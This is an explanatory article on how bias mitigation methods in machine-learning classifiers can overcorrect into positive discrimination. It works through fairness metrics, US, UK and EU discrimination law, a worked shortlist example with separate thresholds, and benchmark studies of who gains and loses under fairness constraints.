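# Positive discrimination as an unintended effect of bias mitigation in automated decisions

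## What it means for an algorithm to discriminate positively

Employers, banks and public bodies use statistical models to help decide whom to interview, lend to or investigate. These models learn from past decisions or outcomes, so if people treated women or an ethnic minority unfairly in the past, a model is likely to do the same. Computer scientists have published hundreds of techniques for preventing this, known as bias mitigation. The term covers any change to training data, a model or its outputs that aims to reduce unfair differences between groups.

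Bias mitigation can overcorrect. A model that used to lower women's scores because of their sex may, after adjustment, raise them for the same reason, so that a woman gets an interview and a man with an equally good record does not. This is positive discrimination, which means preferring someone because of a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts differences in treatment) when the preference favours the group that has historically been treated worse. That group is usually called the "disadvantaged group", and the group it is compared with is called the "advantaged group". It is often hard to tell whether a particular adjustment amounts to positive discrimination, because the same change in the numbers can correct an error about people or give some of them a preference.

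### Scores, thresholds and errors

A binary classifier is a rule that puts each case into one of two classes. Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) use recruitment as their example in *Bias Mitigation Methods*. A company trains a classifier on the applications of people it hired in the past. The classifier predicts whether a new applicant is a good fit from their qualifications, education and years of experience, and the company interviews those with a positive prediction.

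Most classifiers make predictions by comparing a score, typically an estimated probability between 0 and 1, with a threshold. An applicant who scores above the threshold gets an interview. Lowering the threshold gives interviews to more applicants, both suitable and unsuitable.

Comparing the decisions with the truth gives four counts. True positives (TP) are suitable applicants whom the company invites, and false negatives (FN) are suitable applicants whom it turns away. False positives (FP) are unsuitable applicants who get an invitation all the same; true negatives (TN) are unsuitable applicants who do not. Two rates follow:

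True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The true positive rate is the number of suitable people who get an interview divided by the number of all suitable people, not by the number of interviewees. In practice, suitability is measured by a recorded label, such as whether past recruiters hired the person. These labels can be wrong, and wrong more often about one group than another, which is called measurement bias. Much of the dispute about positive discrimination depends on this bias.

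### Comparing groups

Take an invented pool of 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, according to the labels | 60 | 40 |
| Suitable and invited (TP) | 50 | 30 |
| Unsuitable and invited (FP) | 5 | 3 |
| Selection rate | 55% | 33% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 5% |

Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Writing ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, D for the disadvantaged group and A for the advantaged one:

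P(ŷ = 1 | D) = P(ŷ = 1 | A)

The classifier in the table misses this by 22 percentage points. Equal opportunity looks only at people who merit the favourable decision (y = 1), and so compares true positive rates:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, D) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, A)

Here the shortfall is only about 8 points.

American employment practice more often uses a ratio of selection rates:

Selection-rate ratio = P(ŷ = 1 | D) / P(ŷ = 1 | A)

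In the table, the ratio is 33/55, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, from guidelines federal agencies issued in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of unlawful discrimination. The threshold is not a strict rule, and the guidelines do not bind the courts, according to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning. Because the rule uses the ratio of selection rates rather than the difference between them, rates of 10% and 7% fall below the threshold, with a ratio of 0.7, although they are only three points apart.

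These measures conflict when the groups differ in how many of their members deserve the favourable decision. A flawless classifier would invite 60 of the men and 40 of the women, which satisfies equal opportunity but fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.67. To bring the women up to the men's 55 invitations, the company would have to invite at least 15 women labelled unsuitable. If the labels are right, those 15 get a preference. But if the recruiters who produced the labels underrated women, and 60 of the women were in fact suitable, the extra invitations may only correct that mistake, provided that they go to the women whom the recruiters underrated.

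### Where mitigation acts

Deleting the protected attribute from the data often fails to remove disparities between groups, because other features correlate with it. For example, years of experience correlate with age, and postal codes can correlate with race. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that act on the disparity directly. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 341 publications and found that 123 altered the training data, 212 the training procedure and 56 the model after training, with some publications counted more than once.

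Reweighing is an example from the data stage. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) illustrates it with ten past job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job. If sex and success were independent, successful women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records, but they make up 20%. Each successful woman therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for each unsuccessful woman, 0.75 for each successful man and 2 for the unsuccessful man. The classifier then learns from weighted data in which both sexes succeed 60% of the time.

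Reweighing leaves every record unchanged, but another method in the same paper, "massaging", rewrites some of them. In the example, it turns the highest-scoring rejected woman into a success and the lowest-scoring successful man into a failure. Her score was 40% and his was 69%, but both scores came from a model trained on the same ten records. If the records understate women's merit, the scores may well do so too, and the swap may not be the plain preference it appears to be.

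A developer can instead change what training tries to achieve. Training ordinarily minimises a loss, a measure of prediction error. The developer can add a penalty for differences between groups, for example:

loss + λ × |P(ŷ = 1 | A) − P(ŷ = 1 | D)|

The number λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for parity. A fairness constraint instead puts a fixed limit on the difference between groups.

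The simplest method at the output stage is to set a separate threshold for each group. If women need a score of 0.5 and men a score of 0.6, a woman and a man who both score 0.55 get different decisions. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) think this method most strikingly resembles a quota, but they add that any method that enforces demographic parity on groups with different rates of merit produces a "hidden" quota, whatever stage it acts on. Kamiran and Calders had found that such thresholds achieve parity with a comparatively small loss of accuracy. They decided against them because the classifier would need each applicant's sex at the moment of decision, and they wanted to use that information only in training.

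### Two kinds of discrimination in law

In British and EU law, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. The American counterpart, disparate treatment, depends more heavily on the decision-maker's intent. The bans on both also protect members of the advantaged group, so a man whom an employer rejects for being a man can bring a claim.

Indirect discrimination is the use of a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. Its American counterpart, disparate impact, goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a company that had introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. Congress wrote the doctrine into the employment statute in 1991. American doctrine, however, gives more weight to statistics about whole populations, while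 European courts, as Waller and colleagues note in their 2024 article, have tended to favour the circumstances of the individual case.

Usually an employer can obey both prohibitions, but they conflict when a neutral procedure produces a large disparity. An employer who discovers a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 has reason to fear a claim of disparate impact, and the quickest way to raise the ratio is to look at each applicant's sex and adjust the result. But that means treating people differently because of their sex, which the rule against direct discrimination forbids. The US Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about a promotion exam for firefighters. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) cites two Supreme Court justices with deeply opposed views. Harry Blackmun wrote in 1978 that "in order to get beyond racism, we must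 first take account of race". John Roberts wrote in 2007 that the way to end racial discrimination was to stop discriminating by race.

Three terms for measures that favour a disadvantaged group have different meanings. In British and EU law, positive action means measures to help such a group that are lawful within set limits. In British law, positive discrimination means favouring such a group outside those limits. Affirmative action is the American term for measures that favour disadvantaged groups, whether or not they are lawful.

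### Correction or preference

Computer scientists noticed early that mitigation could go too far. In 2011 Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, modelled a biased human decision in two steps. The decision-maker first forms an honest assessment of an applicant's qualifications, G(X), from attributes X that do not include sex. He then adds a fixed amount b for a man or subtracts b for a woman, and decides on the total. Ideal mitigation would remove b and leave G(X) alone. The methods available at the time equalised acceptance rates, which also removed any difference between the sexes in G(X). They tended, in the paper's word, to "overshoot". This was later called overcorrection, which means removing a group's disadvantage and then creating an advantage for it.

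The paper illustrates the idea with an imaginary university to which 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. 80% of the women choose medicine, and 80% of the men choose computer science, which is easier to get into. The university accepts 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a gap of 22 points. Within each programme, however, the men's acceptance rate is only 10 points higher than the women's. If each programme had accepted both sexes at the average of their two rates, 36% of the men and 24% of the women would have got in. So 12 of the 22 points come from the choice of programme and 10 from bias. A method that closes the whole gap overcorrects for the bias and favours women over men who applied to the same programme.

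This arithmetic works only if the choice of programme is a legitimate explanation, and the admissions data cannot establish that. Žliobaitė and colleagues conceded this, and argued that the law or experts in the field have to decide which attributes may explain a difference. Working hours might justify a difference in salary, for instance, but being a husband or a wife would not.

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) repeats the warning that methods which ignore explainable differences introduce reverse discrimination. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) adds that when developers impose certain fairness constraints on data that contain no discrimination, the constraints harm both the advantaged group and anyone who resembles it. For example, because short hair is more common among men, a preference meant to help women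 may cause a short-haired woman to lose job opportunities to an equally qualified woman with long hair.

The problem was not new when Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, surveyed 33 methods from 25 papers and observed that authors rarely discussed the potential for positive discrimination. Waller et al. raised it as a limitation of particular methods, including one that trains a model so that an adversary (a second model) cannot infer people's sex or race from its predictions. The system might then choose women over men, which "may be fair statistically but not contextually". Statistical fairness compares rates between groups, while contextual fairness depends on the circumstances of the decision: who is comparable with whom, what reasons count, and what justifies a difference.

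In their survey, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu also made the stronger claim that many methods inadvertently cause positive discrimination. They inferred this from how the methods work and did not count the people who gained or lost. They treated "affirmative action" as a synonym for positive discrimination and described it as illegal in the UK, which could mislead readers into thinking that British law forbids all measures in favour of a disadvantaged group, when it permits positive action.

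The main reply came from Weerts and colleagues, who argued that calling mitigation a preference assumes the unadjusted system was neutral, when often it was not. If a model learns from the decisions of recruiters prejudiced against women, leaving it unadjusted gives men an unfair advantage, and removing that advantage prevents discrimination. They cite the dating app Breeze, whose developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether recommending dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else would be preferential treatment. The Institute answered that it would not, and that Breeze had a duty to act.

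The reply does not cover every adjustment, and Weerts and colleagues did not claim that it did. Equalising selection rates involves no assumption about which individuals the labels misjudge. It also treats measurement bias as the only reason for the difference between groups, although where recruiters are prejudiced there are usually also real inequalities of education and experience. An algorithm could then "overcorrect and enter the domain of positive action". The training data cannot show where overcorrection begins, because a biased label and an accurate record of an unequal society can look identical, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. For example, if medical research has documented that one racial group has poorer access to care, that is a reason to think that past spending on its members understates their need for treatment, and that a model which predicts need from spending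 requires correction.

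## A shortlist of six: how equal selection rates become a preference

In their 2024 article, Waller and colleagues give the example of a company that can interview six of its twenty job applicants, ten men and ten women. A model predicts that four of the men and two of the women are a good fit, and the authors assume that recruiters follow its predictions. The selection rates are 40% for men and 20% for women, so their ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. After a developer applies a bias mitigation method, the company invites three men and three women, and the ratio is 1. In the authors' view, the company has invited more women because they are women, which is positive discrimination.

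With six places, no shortlist falls between these two. One swap raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1, so a company that only wanted to exceed 0.8 would end up at full parity.

The example gives head counts but not how suitable each applicant is, so it cannot show whether the woman who gained a place deserved it. The table below adds invented scores, each the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant is suitable. The twelve applicants not in the table all score below 0.40.

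| Applicant | Model's score | True probability if the model underrates women by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second man | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First woman | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Third man | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Second woman | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Fourth man | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Third woman | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Fourth woman | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The model's six highest-scoring candidates are four men and two women. Parity requires replacing the fourth man, who scored 0.60, with the third woman, who scored 0.55. The six scores add up to the number of suitable people the company can expect to interview, which falls from 4.40 to 4.35. This is a tiny loss for the company, but if the scores are accurate, the fourth man has lost his interview to a weaker candidate because of his sex.

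Now suppose that the model underrates every woman by 0.10, perhaps because it learned from the decisions of prejudiced recruiters. By the true probabilities, shown in the right-hand column, the best six are three men and three women. This is the same shortlist that parity produced, and the swap raises the expected number of suitable interviewees from 4.60 to 4.65. The fourth man still loses his interview, but he had it only because of the model's mistake.

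In this pool, the same swap is therefore a preference if the model underrates women by less than 0.05, because parity then overcorrects, and a correction if it underrates them by more. If the error exceeds 0.25, parity corrects too little, because the fourth woman is then better than the third man and should have his place.

All this assumes that the model makes the same error about every woman. If it underrates only the fourth woman, whose true probability is 0.65, parity gives the third woman an interview ahead of a stronger man, and the fourth woman is still not interviewed.

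### Why parity needs two thresholds

The example follows a general rule. Suppose that the company wants the best shortlist it can get while inviting the same proportion of each sex. Let p be an applicant's probability of being suitable, and let c be the probability at which an interview is just worth its cost. Inviting someone is then worth p − c, and the company wants to maximise

Σ (p − c), summed over the people it invites

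subject to equal selection rates.

Without the constraint, the company should invite everyone whose p is above c. If the number of places is fixed, c is a cut-off that fills them. In the shortlist, any cut-off between 0.55 and 0.60 gives the original six, so this example uses c = 0.58.

With the constraint, the company should still choose the highest scorers within each sex, since replacing a weaker man with a stronger one improves the shortlist and leaves the selection rates alone. So each sex has its own threshold, and what remains is to find where the two thresholds lie. The standard technique is to put a price, λ, on the gap between the selection rates:

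Σ (p − c) − λ × N × (men's selection rate − women's selection rate)

Here N is the number of applicants. Write π_a for the proportion of applicants who belong to the advantaged group (men) and π_b for the proportion who belong to the disadvantaged group (women). There are then π_a × N men, and inviting one more of them raises the men's selection rate by 1/(π_a × N). At the price above, that costs λ/π_a. Inviting one more woman narrows the gap and earns λ/π_b. The company should invite anyone who still adds to the total, which means:

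a man if p > c + λ/π_a

a woman if p > c − λ/π_b

λ increases from zero until the selection rates match. In the shortlist example, men and women each make up half the applicants, and λ = 0.02 is enough. The threshold becomes 0.62 for men and 0.54 for women, and three men and three women pass. According to *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), the size of λ shows how strongly the constraint moves the decision boundary.

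The smaller group's threshold moves further. If women were only a fifth of the applicants, a λ of 0.02 would raise the men's threshold by 0.025 and lower the women's by 0.10. In a small group, changing a few decisions is enough to move the selection rate by a percentage point, so making most of the adjustment there loses less accuracy. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, similarly explain the dependence on group size by noting that smaller shifts preserve more accuracy.

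Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that the best rule under equal selection rates has this form. They studied pretrial detention, where p is the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released and c is the cost of detaining someone. They also proved that the result holds when the number of people selected is fixed, as in the shortlist. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban give the exact size of the shift in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024). *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found that thresholds remain optimal for a wider range of aims, although in some cases the best rule selects the people below the threshold.

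Setting thresholds of 0.62 for men and 0.54 for women would produce the same shortlist as adding a bonus of 0.08 to every woman's score and holding everyone to 0.62. In general, the bonus is λ/π_a + λ/π_b. A company that imposes parity is therefore acting as if its model underrated women by that amount. The bonus is a correction if the model does underrate them by that amount, and a preference of that size if the scores were already right. The derivation is the same in either case, because λ comes from the gap in selection rates and not from any evidence of error.

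### Why someone has to lose

With six places, the third woman can be added only if someone else is removed. The fourth man loses his place because he is the weakest man on the list, whether or not the model overrated him. Waller and colleagues observe that a strict maximum on favourable decisions makes positive discrimination more likely. Without a maximum, a company could interview everyone and achieve perfect parity, but its accuracy would be poor. Waller and colleagues also mention a proposal by Mittelstadt and others to guarantee each group a minimum rate of favourable decisions, so that nobody achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off, but they doubt that it would work when the number of places is fixed.

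The company can sometimes achieve parity by adding places, though few real pools will make this as easy as the one in the table. The eight highest scorers there are four men and four women, so with two more interviews, a single threshold of 0.40 would achieve parity without anyone losing an invitation.

The number of displaced people can be large. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked for the best rule that detained 30% of them. A single risk threshold detained 40% of the black defendants and 18% of the white ones. When the researchers required equal detention rates, 17% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. An equal number of high-risk defendants went free, and estimated violent crime by released defendants rose by 9%. The 17% is coincidentally close to the proportion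 in the shortlist, where one interviewee in six was selected because of parity.

These estimates assume that recorded arrests show who reoffended. If the police were more likely to arrest black people for the same behaviour, some of the swaps would be corrections, and the real increase in crime would be smaller than 9%.

### Three ways to make the same swap

Few mitigation methods openly set two thresholds, but methods at all three stages can produce the same shortlist. Reweighing, which software such as the Holistic AI library still offers, weights the training records. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of men and women, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women succeeded. Successful women then get a weight of 1.5 and unsuccessful women 0.875, while successful men get 0.75 and unsuccessful men 1.17.

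The effect on the scores is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that someone is suitable divided by the probability that they are not. The weights multiply every woman's odds by 1.5/0.875, or 1.71, and every man's by 0.64. If the model can use sex and learns the weighted proportions exactly, the third woman's score rises from 0.55 to 0.68 and the fourth man's falls from 0.60 to 0.49. The top six are now three men and three women.

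This result reaches exact parity by luck. In the ten-record example from Kamiran and Calders, the weights multiply women's odds by 2.25 and men's by 0.375. Applying those factors to the scores in the table produces a shortlist of four women and two men. Reweighing equalises success rates in the training data but does not guarantee equal rates among new applicants, and here it overshoots parity.

Zeng and colleagues warn that balanced training data do not ensure balanced decisions, and their method searches for the proportions that produce them. A developer could reproduce thresholds of 0.62 for men and 0.54 for women by weighting successful men by 0.38, unsuccessful men by 0.62, successful women by 0.46 and unsuccessful women by 0.54. A model that learned these weighted data perfectly and used an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would choose the same six people as the two separate thresholds.

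Constrained training reaches the same result through λ. The developer either chooses λ directly, as a penalty, or fixes the gap and lets the training procedure find λ. In the shortlist, the swap lowers the expected number of suitable interviewees by 0.05, or 0.0025 per applicant, and closes a gap of 0.20. It therefore becomes worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.0125, and the fourth man then loses his interview although nothing about him has changed.

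Zeng and colleagues achieve the same result by assigning different penalties to errors about each group. If the penalty is 0.62 for inviting an unsuitable man and 0.38 for turning away a suitable one, the model will invite a man only when his probability of being suitable exceeds 0.62. These calculations all assume that the model can use the applicant's sex when making the decision. Classifiers without access to it have to rely on other features.

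Reject-option classification, which Kamiran and others proposed in 2012, leaves the model unchanged but flips some of its decisions in a band around the threshold, where the model is least certain. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, within this band everyone from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable outcome and everyone from the advantaged group gets the unfavourable one. In the version that *fairmodels* (2021) describes, the user chooses the width of the band, and a score moved across the threshold ends up equally far from it on the other side.

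With a threshold of 0.58 and a band reaching 0.05 to either side, only the fourth man and the third woman fall inside the band. His score goes from 0.60 to 0.56 and hers from 0.55 to 0.61, so they change places. If the user widens the band to 0.15 on either side, the fourth woman also replaces the third man, and the shortlist has two men and four women. The second swap replaces a man at 0.70 with a woman at 0.45, a score gap five times as large as in the first swap.

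*Post-processing Algorithms* explains that the method rests on the assumption that biases are most likely to have influenced the ambiguous cases. This is plausible for a human recruiter, who may let prejudice settle a close decision. But a score near the threshold may also mean that the evidence about someone is mixed. The method also moves every man in the band down without evidence that his score was too high.

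### Whether output methods are riskier

Waller and colleagues think that any mitigation method with access to protected attributes risks positive discrimination, and that methods acting on the output are "especially risky" because they often change decisions directly based on those attributes. *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, an earlier workshop paper by Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), also warned that output-based methods are easy to manipulate. A developer can satisfy a metric just by switching enough people in the disadvantaged group to a favourable decision.

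The shortlist gives little reason to think that output methods favour women more than the other methods do, although the danger of manipulation is real. All three methods can remove the same man and admit the same woman, and the largest overshoot in the calculations above, four women to two men, came from both reweighing and reject-option classification. The fourth man could find out more easily under an output method, because the company has a record of his original score, the decision it implied and the change that his sex triggered. With reweighing or constrained training, the company may never have run the unadjusted model, and nobody can identify the point at which he lost his interview. Output methods are therefore riskier for a company that fears a lawsuit, but they may be better for the applicant because he can see the preference and challenge it.

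### Is every change based on sex a preference?

Waller and colleagues use two different definitions of positive discrimination. One is the British legal definition, a preference outside the limits of positive action. The other is in their recommendation for developers, where a method has the potential to discriminate positively if it changes a model's classifications "based on any value of a protected attribute".

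The second definition is much too broad. It covers a correction of 0.10 to scores that are 0.10 too low, and even a change that helps men. It also makes the unadjusted model the standard of fair treatment, which is the mistake Weerts and colleagues criticised. If the model underrates women by 0.10, a man needs a true probability of 0.58 to meet a single threshold of 0.58, while a woman needs 0.68. Using her sex to adjust her score then holds both to the same standard. How far British and EU law accept that argument is a separate question.

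On the first definition, Waller and colleagues are right about their example only if the scores are accurate, and even accurate scores may not be enough. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with mortgage payments if the applicant lost their job. If family support is less common in one ethnic group, the bank can predict defaults more accurately by using ethnicity as a proxy. Kamiran and Calders consider this unethical and illegal, because the bank would be refusing an individual because of a group average. Suppose the third woman scores 0.55 for a similar reason, and would have scored 0.65 if the model had ignored her sex. Her original score may be accurate as an average for women with her record, but removing the effect of her sex is hard to describe as a preference.

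In defence of Waller and colleagues' position, developers seldom know which case they are in. A common check on a model is calibration, which means that among people with the same score, the same proportion in every group turn out to be positive cases. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how a discriminatory model can pass this check. In their example, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. A malicious official uses prior arrests to give black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' prior arrests and gives them all 20%. Every score is calibrated, yet the court detains only black defendants.

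Biased labels are harder still to detect. If recruiters undervalued women, a model that predicts the recruiters' decisions perfectly will also be perfectly calibrated to those decisions. Of the women who score 0.55, 55% will have a favourable label, even if 65% deserved one. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) examines when a constraint can undo such bias. Its theorem on demographic parity depends on conditions about the bias, so a developer would have to know something about the bias before relying on the constraint to remove it.

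Waller and colleagues recommend that new methods avoid positive discrimination where possible. If a method might cause it, they say, its developers should discuss the risk and outline when it might be necessary. The accompanying checklist includes a question on whether developers whose method uses protected characteristics to change classifications have discussed how this could be illegal in some contexts. The article also cites a study of fairness toolkits by Lee and Singh, in which one practitioner worried that some of the tools could cause positive discrimination in employment.

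A developer's answer to the checklist question would be more useful if it stated how large an error the method assumes and what evidence there is for it. In the shortlist example, the company would need evidence from outside the model that the model underrates women like the third woman by more than 0.05. One source might be the later job performance of men and women hired with scores near the threshold, provided the managers who assessed them did not share the recruiters' prejudice.

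## Benchmark experiments: who gains and who loses under a fairness constraint

The shortlist of six used invented scores. Researchers have also run mitigation methods on real and simulated records, which lets them compare the decision about each person before and after mitigation.

### Favouring women without seeing who is a woman

A company may hope to avoid treating the sexes differently by using data on sex only to train a model, not to make decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) tested such a method in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* and found that it still favoured women, through other features that correlate with sex, and did so unevenly.

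Their first experiment simulated 2,000 job applicants. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and men had 11 years of it on average against women's 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. An ordinary classifier learned to select on experience with 96% accuracy, and its selection rate for women was 26% of its rate for men. The researchers then added a constraint that limits the correlation between sex and the classifier's output. Women's selection rate rose to 105% of men's, and accuracy fell to 74%. Because sex was not an input, the constrained classifier favoured applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience whom the ordinary classifier had selected, and it newly selected several long-haired men with less experience. If experience was a fair basis for hiring, there was no error for the constraint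 to correct.

The second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had approved men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers introduced a bias by changing a quarter of the women's approvals to rejections. They trained an ordinary classifier and a constrained one, both without access to applicants' sex. The remaining features, such as country and field of interest, predicted sex only a little better than chance. The constraint raised women's selection rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, the most the method could achieve. In the test data it turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled men's. Many of those who gained were men whose features resembled women's.

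Lipton and colleagues count both results as faults, but the men's gains are easier to defend. The planted bias affected only women's labels, but the ordinary classifier did not use sex as an input, so it lowered the scores of everyone whose features were common among women, including men. Raising those men's scores undid part of the damage. The 43 rejections cannot be defended this way. The researchers had only removed admissions, so the classifier would not have overrated anyone except through ordinary prediction error.

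Separate thresholds for men and women did better on the same data. They reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and nearly full parity when accuracy fell by less than one more percentage point. They also keep the order of applicants within each sex, and a developer can set them so that no woman loses a place. Lipton and colleagues add that hiding sex may make little legal difference. If the other features reveal sex completely, a powerful enough method can reproduce the two thresholds exactly, and they think that method should then be just as suspect. Developers would also have a reason to add features that predict sex but not merit.

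### Masked candidates

*Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) derives mathematically when a fairness constraint helps or harms each group. It calls a classifier attribute-aware if it has access to the protected attribute when making a decision, and attribute-blind otherwise. The paper studies the best possible classifier of each kind, assuming every probability is known exactly, so its results do not depend on a particular training method.

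An attribute-aware classifier applies a separate threshold to each group, as in the shortlist example, so a fairness constraint never lowers the disadvantaged group's selection rate or raises the advantaged group's. A stricter constraint moves both rates further. But the people selected only because the threshold was lowered are less likely to merit selection than those who already passed, so the proportion of people selected from the disadvantaged group who merit it falls or at best stays the same.

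An attribute-blind classifier has to set its threshold by a person's other features, x. For demographic parity, in the notation of the shortlist example, the threshold is:

c + λ × [P(man | x)/π_a − P(woman | x)/π_b]

If x reveals sex with certainty, which it usually does not, this gives the same two thresholds as before. Suppose that men and women apply in equal numbers, c is 0.58 and λ is 0.02. Applicants with a record that belongs to men 80% of the time face a threshold of 0.604, while those with a record that belongs to women 80% of the time face one of 0.556. A woman with the first kind of record and a score of 0.59 loses her interview, and a man with the second kind and a score of 0.57 gains one. Yang and colleagues call such people "masked" candidates, because their features suggest the wrong group. The five rejected women in the admissions experiment were masked.

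A blind constraint can move both groups' selection rates in the same direction because of masked candidates. If it works only by rejecting people whose records look male, some of those people will be women, and both rates fall. Both rise if it works only by accepting people whose records look female, since some of them will be men. Yang and colleagues prove that each can happen under demanding conditions. Their condition for both rates to fall implies that the original classifier selected nobody whose record looked female, while their condition for both to rise implies that it had already selected everyone whose record looked male. Few real candidate pools meet either condition, and outside them the result depends on the data.

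### Gains and losses in practice

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted how often advantaged and disadvantaged groups gained or lost under eight bias mitigation methods. The experiments used four types of model and five datasets, covering income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. Considering one protected attribute at a time gave 256 combinations of method, model type, dataset and attribute, each run 20 times. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 combinations (64%) and fell in 8 (3%). The advantaged group's rate fell in 133 (52%) and rose in 19 (7%).

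When the researchers combined two attributes, such as sex and race, the selection rates of the two least favoured of the four resulting groups rose far more often than they fell, while the most favoured group's rate fell more often than it rose. The second most favoured group's rate rose in 23 of 84 combinations and fell in 25.

Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum, which is slightly too strong because the newest method, MirrorFair, also raised the overall selection rate by an average of 2.3 points. Their fairness metrics cannot detect overcorrection because they measure only the size of a gap, so a five-point lead for women counts the same as a five-point lead for men. But the study also gives average rates for each group, which show which group is ahead. In the table, the advantaged group comes first in each pair.

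| Method | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% / 34.8% | 70.4% / 60.5% | 33.4% / 22.9% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% / 35.4% | 65.4% / 64.9% | 33.4% / 23.5% |
| Equalised odds | 46.5% / 39.2% | 66.0% / 63.1% | 32.3% / 28.7% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% / 38.5% | 64.6% / 66.1% | 29.1% / 26.7% |
| FairSMOTE | 46.2% / 39.7% | 66.9% / 68.7% | 29.9% / 27.9% |

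Under reweighing and FairSMOTE, which rebalances the training data and removes labels it identifies as biased, deserving members of the disadvantaged group became more likely to succeed than deserving members of the advantaged group. By the standard of equal opportunity, both methods overcorrected, but only by 1.5 and 1.8 points. The advantaged group still had the higher selection rate, and its undeserving members were still more likely to succeed than undeserving members of the other group. These results are averages over 32 tasks, so some tasks may have had larger reversals.

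Chen and colleagues also tried to spare the advantaged group by applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group. Compared with applying it to everybody, this gave the advantaged group a higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and made almost no difference to the disadvantaged group. The gap between the groups' selection rates was larger in 16 tasks, and the change required about one extra favourable decision for every 100 people. A lender might be able to approve the extra loans, but a company with six interview places cannot interview more people. The company would also be using different models for men and women.

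### When the disadvantaged group overtakes

Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, ran seven bias mitigation methods on five datasets with default settings. In five of the 35 combinations, the disadvantaged group ended up with the higher selection rate. In six others, it fell further behind than without mitigation, so on this evidence a method is about as likely to widen a gap as to reverse it.

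The largest reversal came from a dataset of American law students. The unmitigated model predicted that non-white students would pass the bar exam 20 percentage points less often than white students, and one mitigation method put them 49 points ahead. But that method had malfunctioned. It almost inverted the ranking, scoring likely failures above likely passes, and its accuracy was 22%. The other four reversals were between 1 and 8 points. Three of them came from a dataset of only 649 Portuguese school pupils, in which boys were the disadvantaged group.

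Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, found a clearer case in the Adult dataset, a set of American census records from 1994 used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Reject-option classification moved the selection-rate ratio from 0.55 to 1.13, past parity. That figure averages five test runs, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so some runs may not have reached parity. When Goethals and colleagues applied the same method to Adult, women remained 5.5 points behind men, so overcorrection evidently depends on more than the choice of method. One team had started from a random forest and the other from a neural network.

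Nizhnichenkov and colleagues also conclude that every method they tried harmed some people "solely on account of mitigation", but their figures do not establish this. They compared the mitigated decisions with the true labels rather than with the original model's decisions. On Adult, the original model already misclassified about 16% of people.

### Who is selected within a group

A small gap between groups can hide very different treatment of the people in them. In the Adult data, 23.9% of people earn more than $50,000. In experiments by Goethals and colleagues, reject-option classification gave a favourable prediction to 39.3% of people. "Learning fair representations", a method that re-encodes the data to remove information about sex, gave a favourable prediction to 0.5%. It came within half a point of demographic parity because it selected almost nobody. On Dutch census data, the same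 method reached perfect parity by selecting everybody.

Goethals and colleagues object to comparing such results directly, because an organisation usually knows roughly how many people it can select. They prefer to compare how each method ranks people and set the thresholds afterwards.

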